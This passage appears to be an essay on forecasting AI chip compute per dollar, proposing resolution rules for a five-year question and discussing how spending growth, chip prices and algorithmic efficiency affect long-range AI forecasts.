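A forecasting question needs rules that still work after years of changes in products and data. Metaculus' *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* (2018) attracted 47 forecasters, whose median forecast was 26.5, but Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous", so nobody learned whether they were right. The draft question below is meant to avoid that.

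> Will compute per dollar in the last quarter of 2031 be at least 1,000 times its level in the last quarter of 2026?
>
> 1. Compute per dollar means peak bit-operations per second, without sparsity, divided by purchase price. Each chip is measured in the number format that gives it the highest figure.
> 2. Compute per dollar is averaged over all AI chips sold to outside customers in the quarter, weighted by spending. Chips that companies make for their own use are excluded.
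> 3. Prices are what buyers paid for the accelerator itself, adjusted with the US Consumer Price Index.
> 4. The answer comes from Epoch AI's chip data as they stand on 31 December 2032. The figures for both quarters must come from the same release.
> 5. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the data, the answer comes from the best chip of each year in Our World in Data's series on GPU performance per dollar.
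> 6. If that series has also ended, three analysts, named when the question opens, each calculate the ratio from published specifications and reported prices, and the median of their results is used.

The second rule is needed because Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips near cost, so a shift in spending towards them could otherwise look like technical progress. The fourth rule allows a year for the data to arrive, since Epoch AI published its figures for the end of 2025 in August 2026. It also means that any change in method affects both quarters equally.

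The fallback series, from Our World in Data, uses peak speed at 32 bits. It would miss gains that exist only in shorter formats, which would make a thousandfold gain harder to reach. Using the series is still better than having no answer, but forecasters should know about this limitation before they start.

A single question about 1,000x will probably resolve "no", and people will learn little from it. Asking about 5x, 10x, 30x and 100x as well would show whether the trend is holding and which forecasters predicted a change.

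Claims about delivered performance need a different source. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes an open benchmark that runs the same kinds of work, including long coding tasks by AI agents, on different makers' chips. Models and software change quickly, so a fair five-year comparison would have to test the old chip again with the new model and up-to-date software.

### What AI forecasters should change

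If the claim is false but the trend holds, forecasts that assumed a thousandfold gain need a large revision, especially for the years after spending stops growing quickly. Forecasts that already use the trend don't need to change.

Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their cost doubled every 13 months. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for 9/13, or nearly 70%, of the growth in performance, and much of that money bought more chips.

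Training costs have been growing about 3.5-fold a year, which can't continue for long. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would be followed in five years by one that costs $525 billion. The table shows how much the largest training runs would grow in five years under different assumptions, if chips' working lives and utilisation stay the same.

| Spending on the largest runs | Compute per dollar on trend (7.3x) | Claim true (1,000x) |
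|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5x a year for five years | 3,900x | 525,000x |
| Grows for two years, then stays flat | 90x | 12,000x |
| Stays flat from now on | 7.3x | 1,000x |

If spending stays flat and chips improve on trend, training compute will grow 1.5-fold a year instead of the recent fivefold. If the claim were true, compute would still grow about fourfold a year, so the end of the spending boom would slow growth only slightly.

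The trend might not continue either if spending stopped growing for a long time. Chipmakers pay for research out of sales, so without revenue growth they would find it harder to keep increasing their research budgets as each improvement gets more difficult. But weaker demand would probably also reduce their profit margins, which would raise compute per dollar for a while. Once spending levels off, 49% a year could therefore be too high or too low.

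These inputs can change long-range forecasts a lot. With Cotra's inputs, her model gave a 46% chance that the computing needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050. Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into the same model and got about 20%. Spending growth was the largest cause of the difference, and chip prices were also important.

But accurate chip forecasts don't guarantee accurate AI forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, found that Cotra had been pretty close on both spending and compute prices. Her large error was in algorithms. She expected their efficiency to improve about 30% a year, but it improved about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7x and 243x. Mistaking a price trend of 49% a year for one of 32% causes an error of less than a factor of two over the same period.

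The price users will pay for AI also needs a separate forecast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell 5- to 10-fold a year. That is slower than the 13-fold fall Roodman and Bye report, but far faster than chips improve.
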